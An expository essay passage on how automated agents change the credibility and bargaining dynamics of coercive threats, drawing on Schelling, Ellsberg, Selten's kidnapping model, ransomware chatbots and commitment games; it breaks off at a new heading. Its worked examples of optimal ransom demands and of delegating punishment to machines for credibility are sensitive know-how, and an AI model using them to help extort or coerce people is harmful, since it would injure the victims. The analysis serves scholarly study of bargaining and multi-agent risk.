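# How Automated Agents Change the Credibility and Bargaining Dynamics of Coercive Threats

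## What a coercive threat is and where automation enters it

In a coercive threat, one party (the threatener) announces that harm will follow unless another party (the target) meets a demand. Kidnappers, striking unions and nuclear powers all make such threats. Economists and political scientists have studied them as a form of bargaining since the 1950s, mostly assuming people on both sides, although the literature has included trip-wires and time locks from the start. Programs can now write the demand, inflict the harm or reply for the target, and how far the older reasoning applies in these cases is an open question.

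One example is ransomware, software that criminals use to encrypt a firm's files so they can sell back the key. In July 2025 the security company Picus Security described a new criminal brand, Global Group, which an anonymous seller had introduced on a crime forum the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) reports that a firm the group has attacked goes to a hidden web portal with an AI chatbot, where it can upload some locked files to check that the group can unlock them. A timer runs on the page, and the messages escalate towards threats to publish stolen data. IT Brew's article puts the demands at "up to" a million dollars and Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* puts them at "upward of" a million, though both rely on the same Picus report.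 The automation is only partial, because the group's criminal affiliates can watch the conversation and step in, and people can still set the deadlines. The firm's negotiator therefore has to guess whether a person or the chatbot is writing the messages, and whether a person or software will decide about the leak.

### Threats, warnings and offers

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) reserves the word "threat" for announcing a harmful act that the speaker would clearly prefer not to carry out if the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would presumably rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, Schelling would call that a warning, because he has every reason to do it.

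A ransom demand is part warning and part threat. The gang loses nothing by keeping the key and little by publishing an archive, so to that extent the firm is hearing a warning. But if the firm offers a third of the price, the gang would rather accept than get nothing, so its statement that it will take the full sum or walk away is a threat by Schelling's test. "Coercive threat" in the broad sense covers both. Seeing the speaker's incentives is enough for the target to believe a warning, but the target needs some further reason to believe a strict threat.

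Threats and offers are both conditional proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* compares an armed robber with a travel salesman, each of whom tells a stranger what will happen if she pays and what will happen if she doesn't. The difference depends on a baseline, the situation she would normally be in without the proposal. The robber is making a threat because refusing him leaves her worse off than that baseline, while refusing the salesman does not.

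The baseline for ransomware needs to be chosen carefully because the files are already unreadable when the demand arrives, and compared with that situation, the gang is selling something useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating in return for some act. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave presumably prefers the one without beatings. By the same reasoning, a gang that created the loss cannot turn its demand into a sale by pointing to the loss. Nozick also counted coercion only where the target gives in, which is awkward for measuring threats because it excludes those that targets refuse. It is more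 useful to call a threat coercive whether or not it works.

Threats also differ in whether they are meant to prevent an action or to force one. The first kind is deterrence. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, proposed the word "compellence" for the second. The United States used both in the Cuban crisis of 1962. Its threats failed to deter the installation of missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy then needed a naval blockade to get them out. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, since without one the target can always put off complying. Compellence also often requires a harm that has already begun and that stops when the target complies. An attack that locks the target's files and starts a timer closely fits this description.

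Extortion is a coercive threat that aims to get something, usually money, to which the threatener has no claim. It is nearly always compellent, because the target has to hand something over. A government that threatens to retaliate against an invader is not extorting anyone, though it faces much the same problem of making its threat credible.

### Two beliefs, and how each can fail

A threat gives the target a real choice only if the target believes that refusal will bring the harm and that compliance will prevent or undo it. The strength of the first belief is the credibility of the threat, and the strength of the second is the credibility of the accompanying promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, which is required whenever the bargain leaves somebody an incentive to cheat.

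A target can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Schelling retells a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because the captive knows that a dead man can't tell them, which makes the threat weak. Kidnapping has the opposite problem. Nobody doubts that the kidnapper can kill, but a released captive can inform on him, so the family has reason to doubt that payment will bring the captive home. Schelling describes captor and captive both searching for a way to bind the captive to silence. Likewise, a firm that pays to keep its data private cannot check that the gang deleted its copy. The test decryption on Global Group's portal helps only a little, because it proves that the gang has a working key but not that the gang will hand it over.

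A record of success is better evidence that someone keeps promises than that they carry out threats. A forum essay, *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, points out that someone who has kept four promises in a row has given evidence about the fifth, while someone whose four threats all succeeded has never had to carry one out. Each time a ransomware victim pays and gets the files back, there is more evidence that the gang keeps its promise, but evidence about whether it carries out its threat can come only from victims who refused to pay.

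A little arithmetic puts the two beliefs on the same scale. Let *L* be the loss, *r* the probability that the firm assigns to suffering it after refusing, and *c* the probability that it assigns to suffering it after paying. Refusing costs *rL* on average. Paying a price *p* costs *p* + *cL*. The firm does better by paying as long as

*p* < (*r* − *c*)*L*.

Take a loss of $1,000,000, with *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1. The firm will pay up to $800,000. Now let it hear that the gang often fails to return keys, so that *c* rises to 0.6, and the limit drops to $300,000. A firm that trusts the gang to return keys but suspects a bluff, with *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, arrives at the same $300,000. (The sum leaves out legal trouble, and any dislike of gambling or of paying criminals.)

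### From beliefs to a price

That limit is the firm's reservation price, the most a target would pay. The threatener also has one, the least it would accept. Under the original beliefs, the firm's limit is $800,000. Suppose the gang won't settle below $200,000, because word of cheap settlements would reach its next targets. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than the disagreement outcome, which is what each gets if they reach no deal. Here, the firm would have an expected loss of $900,000 and the gang would get nothing. In an ordinary sale, the disagreement outcome is the situation before talks began, but in extortion the threatener has deliberately made it worse, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate.

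Where the price falls between the two reservation prices depends a good deal on procedure. In an ultimatum, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The price will be just under $800,000 if the gang makes the offer and the firm believes it is final, and just over $200,000 if the firm makes the offer and the gang believes it is final.

In alternating-offers bargaining, the sides take turns making offers, and delay costs something. Suppose the gang makes the first demand and the firm can reply a week later with a final counteroffer, by which time lost business has cut the key's value to the firm from $800,000 to $680,000. The firm would then offer $200,000, the gang's reservation price, and come out $480,000 ahead of no deal. The gang can work this out beforehand. The highest opening demand the firm will accept is $320,000, which leaves it as well off as waiting would. The same two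 reservation prices can therefore yield $800,000, $320,000 or $200,000, depending on who makes the final offer and whether the other side believes it is final.

In the example, both sides have knowledge that they seldom have in practice. Schelling remarks that the father of a kidnapped boy will not get far in guessing the kidnapper's lowest price by imagining himself as the kidnapper. Much of real bargaining consists of trying to learn the other side's limit while misstating one's own.

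### Where a program can stand, and what sort of program

An automated agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, its principal, without the principal's approval of each step. Such an agent can make the demand, as Global Group's chatbot does. It can carry out the harm, for instance by releasing data when a timer reaches zero. It can also respond to the threat on the target's behalf. Schelling mentions simpler precursors of this last role, including trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and time locks on bank vaults, which leave a robber with nothing to gain from threatening a clerk who cannot open the vault.

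Automating one of these jobs does not change the others. If a chatbot writes the messages while an affiliate decides about the leak, the firm has no new reason to expect the leak. But it may have one if a program controls the leak, even when a person writes every message. Giving a program control of the harm can be a commitment, a step that removes or penalises a party's own later choice to act differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment in much the same way. Its example applies commitment to the promise in a ransomware attack, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. Automation could therefore strengthen either of the target's two beliefs without strengthening the other.

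Automating the target also complicates coercion. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", because coercion needs somebody with something to lose. A program that negotiates for a firm has no files of its own to lose, so the pressure must either reach the firm through the program or act on the goal the firm gave it. Hammond and colleagues also expect threats of the second kind, such as hacking an AI system to limit its resources.

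Programs also differ in how they respond to events. A fixed program follows one rule throughout, such as releasing at zero or never going below $500,000. A learning program revises its rule as results come in, so it may behave differently next month than it does today. Hammond and colleagues call agents non-adaptive if their strategies stay fixed and adaptive if a learning algorithm keeps changing them. Language-model agents, which run on systems that read and write ordinary text, are hard to classify this way. The model's parameters may stay the same throughout a negotiation, which would make the agent non-adaptive by that definition. Unlike a timer, though, the agent may change what it writes next in response to a good argument, or a false one, from the other side.

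### Three questions about automation

Automation makes threats more credible if, among targets who face the same demand and the same possible harm, those who learn that a program will carry out the threat think harm after refusal is more likely than those who learn that a person will decide. Asking targets how likely they think harm is tests this better than counting payments, because more firms will pay if *r* rises or if *c* falls, and only *r* concerns the threat.

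Does automation make threats more rigid? Rigidity is failure to change a demand or a refusal when new information or a counteroffer arrives. Detecting it requires comparing a person and a program in the same role. If both see accounts proving that the firm can raise only $300,000, and the person lowers the price but the program does not, the program is more rigid. A high demand is not rigid in itself, and neither is holding firm when nothing new has come in. Rigidity can also do much more harm than losing a deal. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a false positive in a nuclear submarine's warning system, with no human in the loop to catch it.

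Automation may also make the parties easier to exploit. Exploitability is how much the other side can gain by learning an agent's predictable behaviour and playing on it, so we can measure it by comparing opponents. If a firm that has studied the gang's chatbot settles at $220,000 where a newcomer in the same position pays $320,000, the chatbot's predictability has cost the gang $100,000. A target's agent can be exploitable too, for example if it always pays in the last hour before a deadline. Hammond and colleagues describe a parallel that doesn't involve AI, in which the restaurant chain Red Lobster committed itself to an "Endless Shrimp" deal and customers adapted. Some have blamed the deal for the chain's bankruptcy.

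### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorists can work out what follows from stated incentives and beliefs, as in the ransom arithmetic, but not what people actually believe. Records of kidnap and ransomware negotiations involve real money and real fear. However, they cover only cases that somebody documented and released, and nobody randomly assigned victims to flexible and inflexible gangs. A reported case of AI-run extortion can establish that something happened, but it is hard to say what the AI changed without a human extortionist in the same position for comparison. Several news stories may also rely on one company's investigation, as they do for Global Group.

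Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time. Laboratory experiments with people do this for small stakes. Surveys can present a nuclear crisis to many respondents, but they measure judgement about a scenario, which may differ from conduct in a real crisis. With language models, researchers can run the same negotiation hundreds of times with a single sentence of the instructions changed. The results are specific to the models and instructions used, and developers replace those models within months.

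## When giving up discretion makes a threat believable

Many threats would hurt whoever carried them out. Workers who strike lose wages, and a state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival invites retaliation. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) treats the threatener's basic problem as getting the victim to believe a threat that would be irrational to carry out. He studies this with a small game in which the victim can comply or resist and the threatener can accept the result or punish.

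Suppose a threatener demands $60,000. Carrying out the harm would cost the threatener $5,000 and the target either $100,000 or $30,000. The target knows which, but the threatener knows only that there is a 70% chance it is $100,000.

| Target | Threatener | Threatener's result | Target's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | accepts | +60 | −60 |
| complies | punishes anyway | +55 | −160 or −90 |
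| resists | accepts | 0 | 0 |
| resists | punishes | −5 | −100 or −30 |

Once the target has refused, punishing it leaves the threatener 5 worse off and brings in no money, so a threatener who decides at that point will not punish. The target can predict this, so it refuses even if punishment would leave it 100 worse off. Raising the target's loss to 10,000 would change nothing, because the threatener's decision to punish doesn't depend on that loss. Shavell and Spier (2002) reach the same result in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, where the threatener can commit neither to punishing a target that refuses nor to sparing one that pays. In their model, a threat extracts no money if carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off.

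Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). Handing the decision to a machine is mainly a way of doing the first.

### What binding oneself is worth

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea of commitment as a graduate student, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. His 1956 essay illustrates the idea with a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. Schelling concludes that a seller who sees the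 bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A threatener can change its own position in the same way. Let it hand the punishment to a machine that is certain to act unless 60 arrives by the deadline. The target who would lose 100 pays. The target who would lose 30 refuses, and the machine punishes it. On average the threatener makes

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 5 = 40.5.

The threat's value has risen from zero to 40.5, although the machine can do no more damage than the threatener could. The harm occurs in 30% of cases.

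Schelling writes that the more certain it is that a threatener will respond to defiance, the less likely it is that the response will ever be needed. That holds if the threatener knows what the target can bear. Here it doesn't know, and a more reliable machine would not help the target who would lose only 30. The threatener could avoid all harm by demanding slightly less than 30, which everyone would pay, but it would make 10.5 less than by demanding 60. With a demand just under 100, it would make about 68.5, and harm would still occur in 30% of cases. A threatener who cares only about money will therefore accept some punishments to collect larger payments. Demanding 60 makes more money than demanding slightly less than 30 as long as more than about 54% of targets would lose 100.

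Long before they had machines for it, people found ways to make threats believable even when carrying them out would hurt the threatener, often by relying on reputation. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has later accidents to consider. Dal Bó and coauthors model a corrupt judge who gains from being known to give defendants harsher sentences than they deserve if they don't pay bribes. In the example, a threatener who loses 5 by punishing one refuser still comes out ahead if this makes even one later target certain of punishment, since that certainty is worth 40.5. But this requires a later target who hears about the punishment. A machine that binds the threatener to carry out the threat would work even for someone who makes only one threat and has no history.

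(All of this assumes that only the threatener can bind itself. A target that has already bound itself to refuse is a different problem.)

### How much risk is enough

The target doesn't have to be certain of the harm to pay. If it would lose 100 and thinks that refusal brings the harm with probability *r*, refusing costs 100*r* on average and paying costs 60, so it pays when *r* is above 0.6. Bargaining theorists call this threshold, the demand divided by the loss, the target's critical risk. For the target who would lose 30, the threshold is 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so even the certainty of harm won't make this target pay 60.

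As in the earlier ransomware calculation, a target who doubts the promise to withhold the harm if it pays is harder to coerce, because its critical risk rises by the chance of suffering the harm even after paying.

Because the critical risk is below 1, a threatener can threaten a chance of harm instead of the harm itself. Schelling (1980) devotes a part of *The Strategy of Conflict* to strategies with a random ingredient. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, retells his best-known illustration, in which two mountain climbers are roped together and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump isn't believable, since both would die, but the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other may give in to avoid an accident.

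Suppose the machine draws lots and punishes 65% of refusals. That is still above the critical risk, so the target who would lose 100 pays. The threatener now makes 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 0.65 × 5, or about 41, on average, and harm occurs in 19.5% of cases instead of 30%. The threatener gains only about half a unit compared with certain punishment. But suppose it would lose 200 by punishing, as it might if the target could hit back. It would then lose 18 on average with certain punishment but still make 3 with the lottery. This is why threats that leave punishment to chance matter most where carrying them out would be a disaster for both sides, as in nuclear crises.

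The lottery also needs commitment, because a threatener who is free to choose after a refusal would rather not draw. The climber avoids this problem by creating the risk before the other person has answered, but then an accident can also happen to someone who is about to comply. If one in ten of those who would comply suffers the harm anyway, the critical risk is 0.7 and the 65% lottery no longer works. Nobody can check whether a human threatener means to punish with a probability of 65% or 20%, but a programmer can write the odds into code, where an expert can read them.

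### Selten's angry kidnapper

Reinhard Selten, another game theorist, built a model of kidnapping in 1976 in which irrationality makes the threat credible. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it before extending it. The kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, and the family offers some amount *C*, which may be lower. With probability

α = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*)

the kidnapper takes the offer badly and kills the hostage. The constant *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how violently the kidnapper reacts. An offer of the full demand is safe, and an offer of nothing leads to a killing with probability *a*. If the kidnapper keeps his temper, he decides rationally, and he then always releases the hostage for whatever the family has offered. Killing brings no ransom, and if the police catch him he is at least as badly off as he would have been after a release. The family therefore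 has only his anger to fear.

To see the effect, count the hostage's death as a loss of 100, leave the police out, and let *a* be 0.5. If the kidnapper demands 60, the family does best to offer 20 and accept a one-in-three chance of a killing. The kidnapper then collects 13.3 on average. If he demands 33.3, the family does best to pay in full and the hostage goes free. That is the most he can ask for without the family starting to haggle, and it is also the demand that earns him the most. In general, if *W* is the family's loss from a death and *q* is the probability that the police catch him, his best demand is

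*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [*W*/(1 − *q*)].

In the model, better policing raises the ransom because police who catch the kidnapper after a release return the money, so the family has less to lose by paying. The kidnapper still gains less from the crime overall, because he is more likely to go to prison. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage has died, and find that extra effort to catch killers does not make families more willing to pay.

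Replacing the kidnapper with a program without anger would weaken the threat. The best demand falls from 33.3 to 9.1 when *a* is 0.1, to about 1 when *a* is 0.01, and to nothing when *a* is zero. A program that picks the most profitable action at every step would always release the hostage, and a family that knew this would offer nothing.

But a programmer can build a machine that doesn't recalculate at every step and instead follows a fixed rule to release the hostage if the family pays the full demand and kill the hostage otherwise. A family certain of that rule would pay any demand up to 100, because even a small cut in the offer would get the hostage killed. Selten's kidnapper can never get as much as 50, however violent he is, because each small cut adds only a small risk and the family finds some cuts worth making.

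The fixed rule also makes underpayment much more dangerous for the hostage. If a family can raise only 55 of the 60 demanded, Selten's kidnapper, with *a* at 0.5, would kill the hostage with a probability of about 4%, whereas the program would do so with certainty. Removing discretion makes the threat both more credible and more rigid, and in this model the family pays to avoid the consequences of that rigidity.

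Anger also has the advantage of often being visible. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A family dealing with a program has to learn its rule some other way.

### What the target has to know about the program

Game theorists have long treated agents as commitment devices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how a player can commit to a strategy by giving a delegate irreversible instructions to play it. How believable the commitment is depends a good deal on whether the other side can see those instructions.

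Suppose targets can't see the program and have only the threatener's word that it will punish a refusal. If they believed the threatener, it would make 40.5 with a program that does punish and 42 with one that secretly does nothing. The difference is the cost of punishing the 30% who refuse. The harmless program is always better for the threatener. Targets who think this through will expect it and refuse, so the threat is as empty as it was without a machine.

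*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) shows that the same holds for contracts between a principal and a hired agent. A contract that outsiders can't see cannot commit the principal to anything, at least when everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to work. The paper adds that these conditions will typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal wrote to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent as a side effect.

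Something similar could happen with software. If a threatener had so many targets that having a person review each refusal would cost more than 5 a case, letting the program punish everyone who refuses would be cheaper than paying somebody to hold it back. A target who knew those costs could believe the threat without seeing any code.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which hidden delegation helps. In the paper's analysis, whether it helps depends on the chance that the other side will observe the delegation, on whether the game may be repeated, and on whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives. A timer has instructions, while a program that learns from rewards is closer to an agent with incentives. If the program's reward is the threatener's profit in each separate case, it will learn that punishing refusers costs 5 and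 earns nothing.

In the running example, even a small chance of inspection favors the real program over a harmless one. Suppose some fraction of targets can examine the program and see for certain what it does, while the rest believe the threatener. A harmless program loses the payments of those who look, so the real one is more profitable once about 4% of targets can look (1.5 divided by 42). If the targets who can't look start out assuming a bluff, the real program has to punish many more of them, and about 11% of targets must be able to look before installing it is profitable at all.

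That calculation assumes that anyone who inspects the program sees it accurately. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise in the observation can eliminate the benefit of committing first. Suppose every target receives an expert's report on the program that is right 99% of the time. If targets are already sure that the threatener has installed the real program, they will attribute any report of a harmless one to the expert's 1% error rate, and pay. The threatener can then save money by installing the harmless program instead. So there is no equilibrium in which targets are sure that the program is real.

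*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that the result depends on restricting players to pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. If players can randomise and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, the threatener installs the real program about 99.3% of the time, which leaves just enough doubt for targets to take a report of a harmless program seriously. The target who would lose 100 always pays after a report of a real program, and pays about 96% of the time after a report of a harmless one. The threatener makes 40.48 on average, compared with 40.5 under perfect observation.

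Experimental evidence also goes against the stronger reading of Bagwell. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like his, in which the quality of the signal varied. Experienced players did not behave as his result predicts. The experiment tested commitment in general, without any threat of harm, but it suggests that people don't ignore a good signal just because it is imperfect.

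The cost of inspection may be a more serious obstacle than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first mover has the same effect as making the move unobservable. A target who is sure what an inspection will find has no reason to pay for one, and if nobody inspects, the threatener can cheat. The 4% and 11% above therefore hold only if some targets inspect for other reasons or if inspection is free. A threatener who relies on a machine has to make its workings easy to see, which also makes them easier for the target to study and exploit.

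It is easy to announce that a machine is in charge, and people do lie about delegating decisions. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder can veto it. The proposer could hand the decision to a third person, but the responder could not verify who had made it. A significant share of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. The third player was a person rather than a program, but a threatener who can claim that "the system decides" has the same temptation to lie.

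### Stop buttons, bribes and second thoughts

A target who can read the program still has reason to doubt the threat if the threatener can stop it. After a refusal, a threatener with a stop button faces the original choice between losing 5 and losing nothing, and it will press the button. Secret reprogramming creates the same problem, because an expert who reads the code on Monday learns little about what it will do on Friday if the threatener can replace it on Wednesday. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, passed launch authority to an official in a bunker rather than launching by itself.

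Giving control to an outsider helps only if the outsider won't undo the arrangement. In Schelling's house example, the seller can offer the third party who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has a reason to agree, because otherwise the buyer pays $16,000 for the house and the third party gets nothing. So the bet only changes whom the seller bargains with. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with so many people that reaching them all would be too expensive. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. For an automated threat, whoever runs the computer or can change the code is in the third party's position.

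Both sides may also want to change the terms after a refusal. If the target who would lose 30 refuses, the punishment will leave it 30 worse off and the threatener 5 worse off. Both would do better if the threatener reset the machine to accept 25. But the threatener can't tell its targets apart, and once targets learn that a refusal brings a second, lower demand, the one who would lose 100 also has a reason to refuse. If every target held out and settled at 25, the ability to renegotiate would reduce the threatener's average gain from 40.5 to 25.

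Schelling also describes a stage after a threat has failed when both parties want to undo the commitment but may be unable to agree how, because different ways of undoing it favour different sides. And renegotiation doesn't always destroy commitment. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals who announce their agents' contracts in public and can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcements can still commit the principals to some extent. Whether they do depends on how each principal's welfare responds to the other side's actions, and on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, meaning that more of an action by one agent makes the other want to do more as well. The agents play a general game for two rival principals, so it isn't obvious how far the result extends to a threatener and its target.

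A commitment can also fail because its terms are vague. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, since once the threat has failed, both parties will want to find that it doesn't apply. In his example from 1950, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody would be able to tell whether it had rewarded or penalised a country, and the announcement was not very believable.

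A program with a clear trigger, such as whether 60 has been received by noon on Friday, avoids this problem, but the trigger must be something the program can detect. Schelling accepts that a precise threat may need arbitrary elements, such as a penalty for carrying weapons when the real concern is their use. Likewise, a program that checks only for payment will punish a target whose bank delayed the transfer the same way as one that never meant to pay.

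Schelling also describes talking an opponent out of a commitment by showing that its terms don't cover the case or that the opponent has miscalculated. Unlike a timer, a language-model agent that controls the harm can follow such an argument, which gives the target a reason to try one. Schwartz and Horowitz base their theory on the point that computers don't care, unless someone programs them to, that using nuclear weapons may be irrational or disastrous. That is certainly true of a timer but less clearly true of a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing about why people should avoid such things. A threatener who wanted commitment above all would therefore have some reason to prefer a timer.

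### When the harm costs nothing to inflict

Everything above assumes that carrying out the punishment leaves the threatener 5 worse off, but a ransomware gang loses nothing by keeping a decryption key. For this reason, Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, change the formula in Selten's game when they adapt it to ransomware, so that an offer of nothing always ends the talks. They argue that a kidnapper might hesitate to kill even when the family offers nothing, but a criminal who only has to leave files locked has no such reason to hold back. The gang doesn't need a machine to make this part of the threat believable, though it might still want one to hold out for 60 when the target offers 25.

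The target's doubts then shift to the promise to return the data. Even if the target is certain to lose 100 by refusing, it will pay 60 only if it puts the chance of losing the data after payment below 40%. Ryan and colleagues assume that the gang always tries to return the data, because a bad reputation would reduce what later victims pay. But the key can still fail. Ransomware has to encrypt quickly to avoid detection, and the resulting mistakes can destroy files permanently, which the victim usually discovers only after paying. Even a program that released the key automatically on payment couldn't repair those files.

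Promises are weaker still where the threatener would profit from carrying out the threat. Suppose that a gang has copied a firm's records and could sell them for 2, whether or not the firm has paid. Shavell and Spier find that the outcome depends on whether the threatener can repeat the threat after a payment. If there is a known last round, the threatener carries out the threat in that round whatever the victim has done, so paying then would gain the victim nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the victim never pays and the threatener carries out the threat.

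If there is no last round, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener does not carry out the threat because it expects more. In the example, the firm's future payments would always have to be worth more than 2 to the gang. A single large payment would not protect the firm, because once the gang had the money, it would again gain nothing by keeping the records to itself.

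## What happens when both sides can bind themselves

A target can bind itself too. A firm might give its negotiating software a limit on what it can pay that nobody on the staff can raise, much as a bank puts a time lock on its vault. Whichever side commits first has an advantage, because the other must then take what is left or get nothing. But if both commit before seeing the other's move, there may be no price that both machines will accept.

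### A pie of ten slices

Suppose the gains from a deal are divided into ten equal slices. In the earlier ransomware example, where the gang would settle for $200,000 and the firm would pay up to $800,000, each slice is worth $60,000. Each side can try to commit to taking nine slices, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one side succeeds, the other does best to accept the remaining slice, so the ransom is $740,000 if the gang succeeds and $260,000 if the firm does. If neither succeeds, they take five slices each. If both succeed, there is no deal and each gets nothing.

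Suppose the other side tries. A side that also tries gets 9 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), 1 with the same probability, and 5 with probability (1 − *q*)², for an average of 5 − 5*q*². A side that abstains gets 1 if the other succeeds and 5 if it fails, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Trying is therefore better when *q* is below 0.8. If the other side abstains, trying is always better, because it yields an average of 5 + 4*q* instead of 5.

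So below 0.8, each side tries to bind itself whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with less than the 5 they would have had if neither could bind itself.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Each side's average | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 4% |
| 50% | 3.75 | 25% |
| 75% | 2.19 | 56% |
| just under 80% | 1.80 | 64% |

Above 0.8 the game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one side is sure the other will try to commit, it does better not to try. There are two stable outcomes in which only one side commits, and if commitment is certain to work, the sides split the pie 9 to 1 and nothing is wasted.

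Either side could be the only one to commit. If neither has reason to expect the other to hold back, the remaining equilibrium has each side trying to commit with probability 4/(5*q*). Each then makes 1.8 on average, and both commit at once 64% of the time, for any *q* from 0.8 to 1. Better technology doesn't reduce deadlock here because each side tries less often, by just enough to cancel the improvement.

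### Why rational negotiators can fail to agree

In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) credits Vincent Crawford with the first formal model of this problem, from 1982, and restates it with simpler payoffs. Both sides announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, each side gets its demand plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each side privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is either zero or, with probability *q*, more than the whole pie. Each side then sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. They split the difference if both accept and get nothing if both stick.

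Dutta shows that for any *q* between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the sides fail to agree with probability *q*². When *q* is below 0.5, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

A plan to split evenly is unstable because asking for more carries little risk. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of being unable to back down (*q* = 0.2) and both plan to ask for 5. A side that instead asks for slightly under 6.67 will get about 5.6 on average. If it can back down, it can still take the 5 that the other side offered. If it can't but the other side can, the other side will accept the remaining 3.33 rather than risk getting nothing. It gets nothing only in the 4% of cases where neither side can back down.

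Two sides that can bind themselves may fail to agree even when they are well informed. In Crawford's model neither side knows the other's costs, but *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) assumes that both sides know the size of the pie and know that the other is rational. Each side can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. The only symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement, and in the two equilibria where neither side randomises, one side gets the whole pie. Efficient compromise is impossible even if the sides can pay each other to reach it.

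The small cost of commitment makes an even split unstable. If one side has committed to demanding 5, the other can collect the remaining 5 without paying for a commitment of its own. But if the other side stays uncommitted, the first does better by demanding all 10.

Dutta describes a later version in which commitments hold only with some fixed probability and both sides always demand the whole pie. The threshold in the pie example was 0.8 because the lone committer left one slice. If it leaves *x* slices, the threshold is 1 − *x*/5, so leaving two lowers it to 0.6. Taking everything raises it to 1, because an opponent who abstains then gets nothing if the commitment succeeds. A greedier commitment therefore makes the other side more likely to risk one too.

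Dutta's own contribution gives some reason for optimism about bargaining between people. Public figures often bind themselves by taking a stand in front of an audience, and both sides can soon see how much each would lose by backing down. In 2011 the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Hazare drew enormous public support and would have lost credibility with his supporters by conceding. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

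Dutta finds much less disagreement when these costs can take any value across a range and each side observes them with slight error. If both sides face the same uncertain cost, there is no disagreement. If their costs are independent, disagreement occurs only if low costs are, roughly, more common than they would be if every value were equally likely. Each side has a reason to ask for less, because a greedy demand leaves the opponent little to gain by conceding and makes the opponent more likely to hold out.

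This restraint depends on backing down being possible but carrying a penalty. When backing down carries no penalty or is impossible, Dutta again finds equilibria with disagreement, even if the conditions are the same for both sides. Software probably falls at one of these extremes because its owner either can override it or can't, whereas a politician who backs down loses some support.

Other models suggest that the danger depends on how commitments work and how well the bargainers know each other. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, outcomes approach a standard compromise from bargaining theory, the generalised Nash solution. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on the demand it supports, and bargainers who know each other well agree at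 once.

### What people do when both can commit

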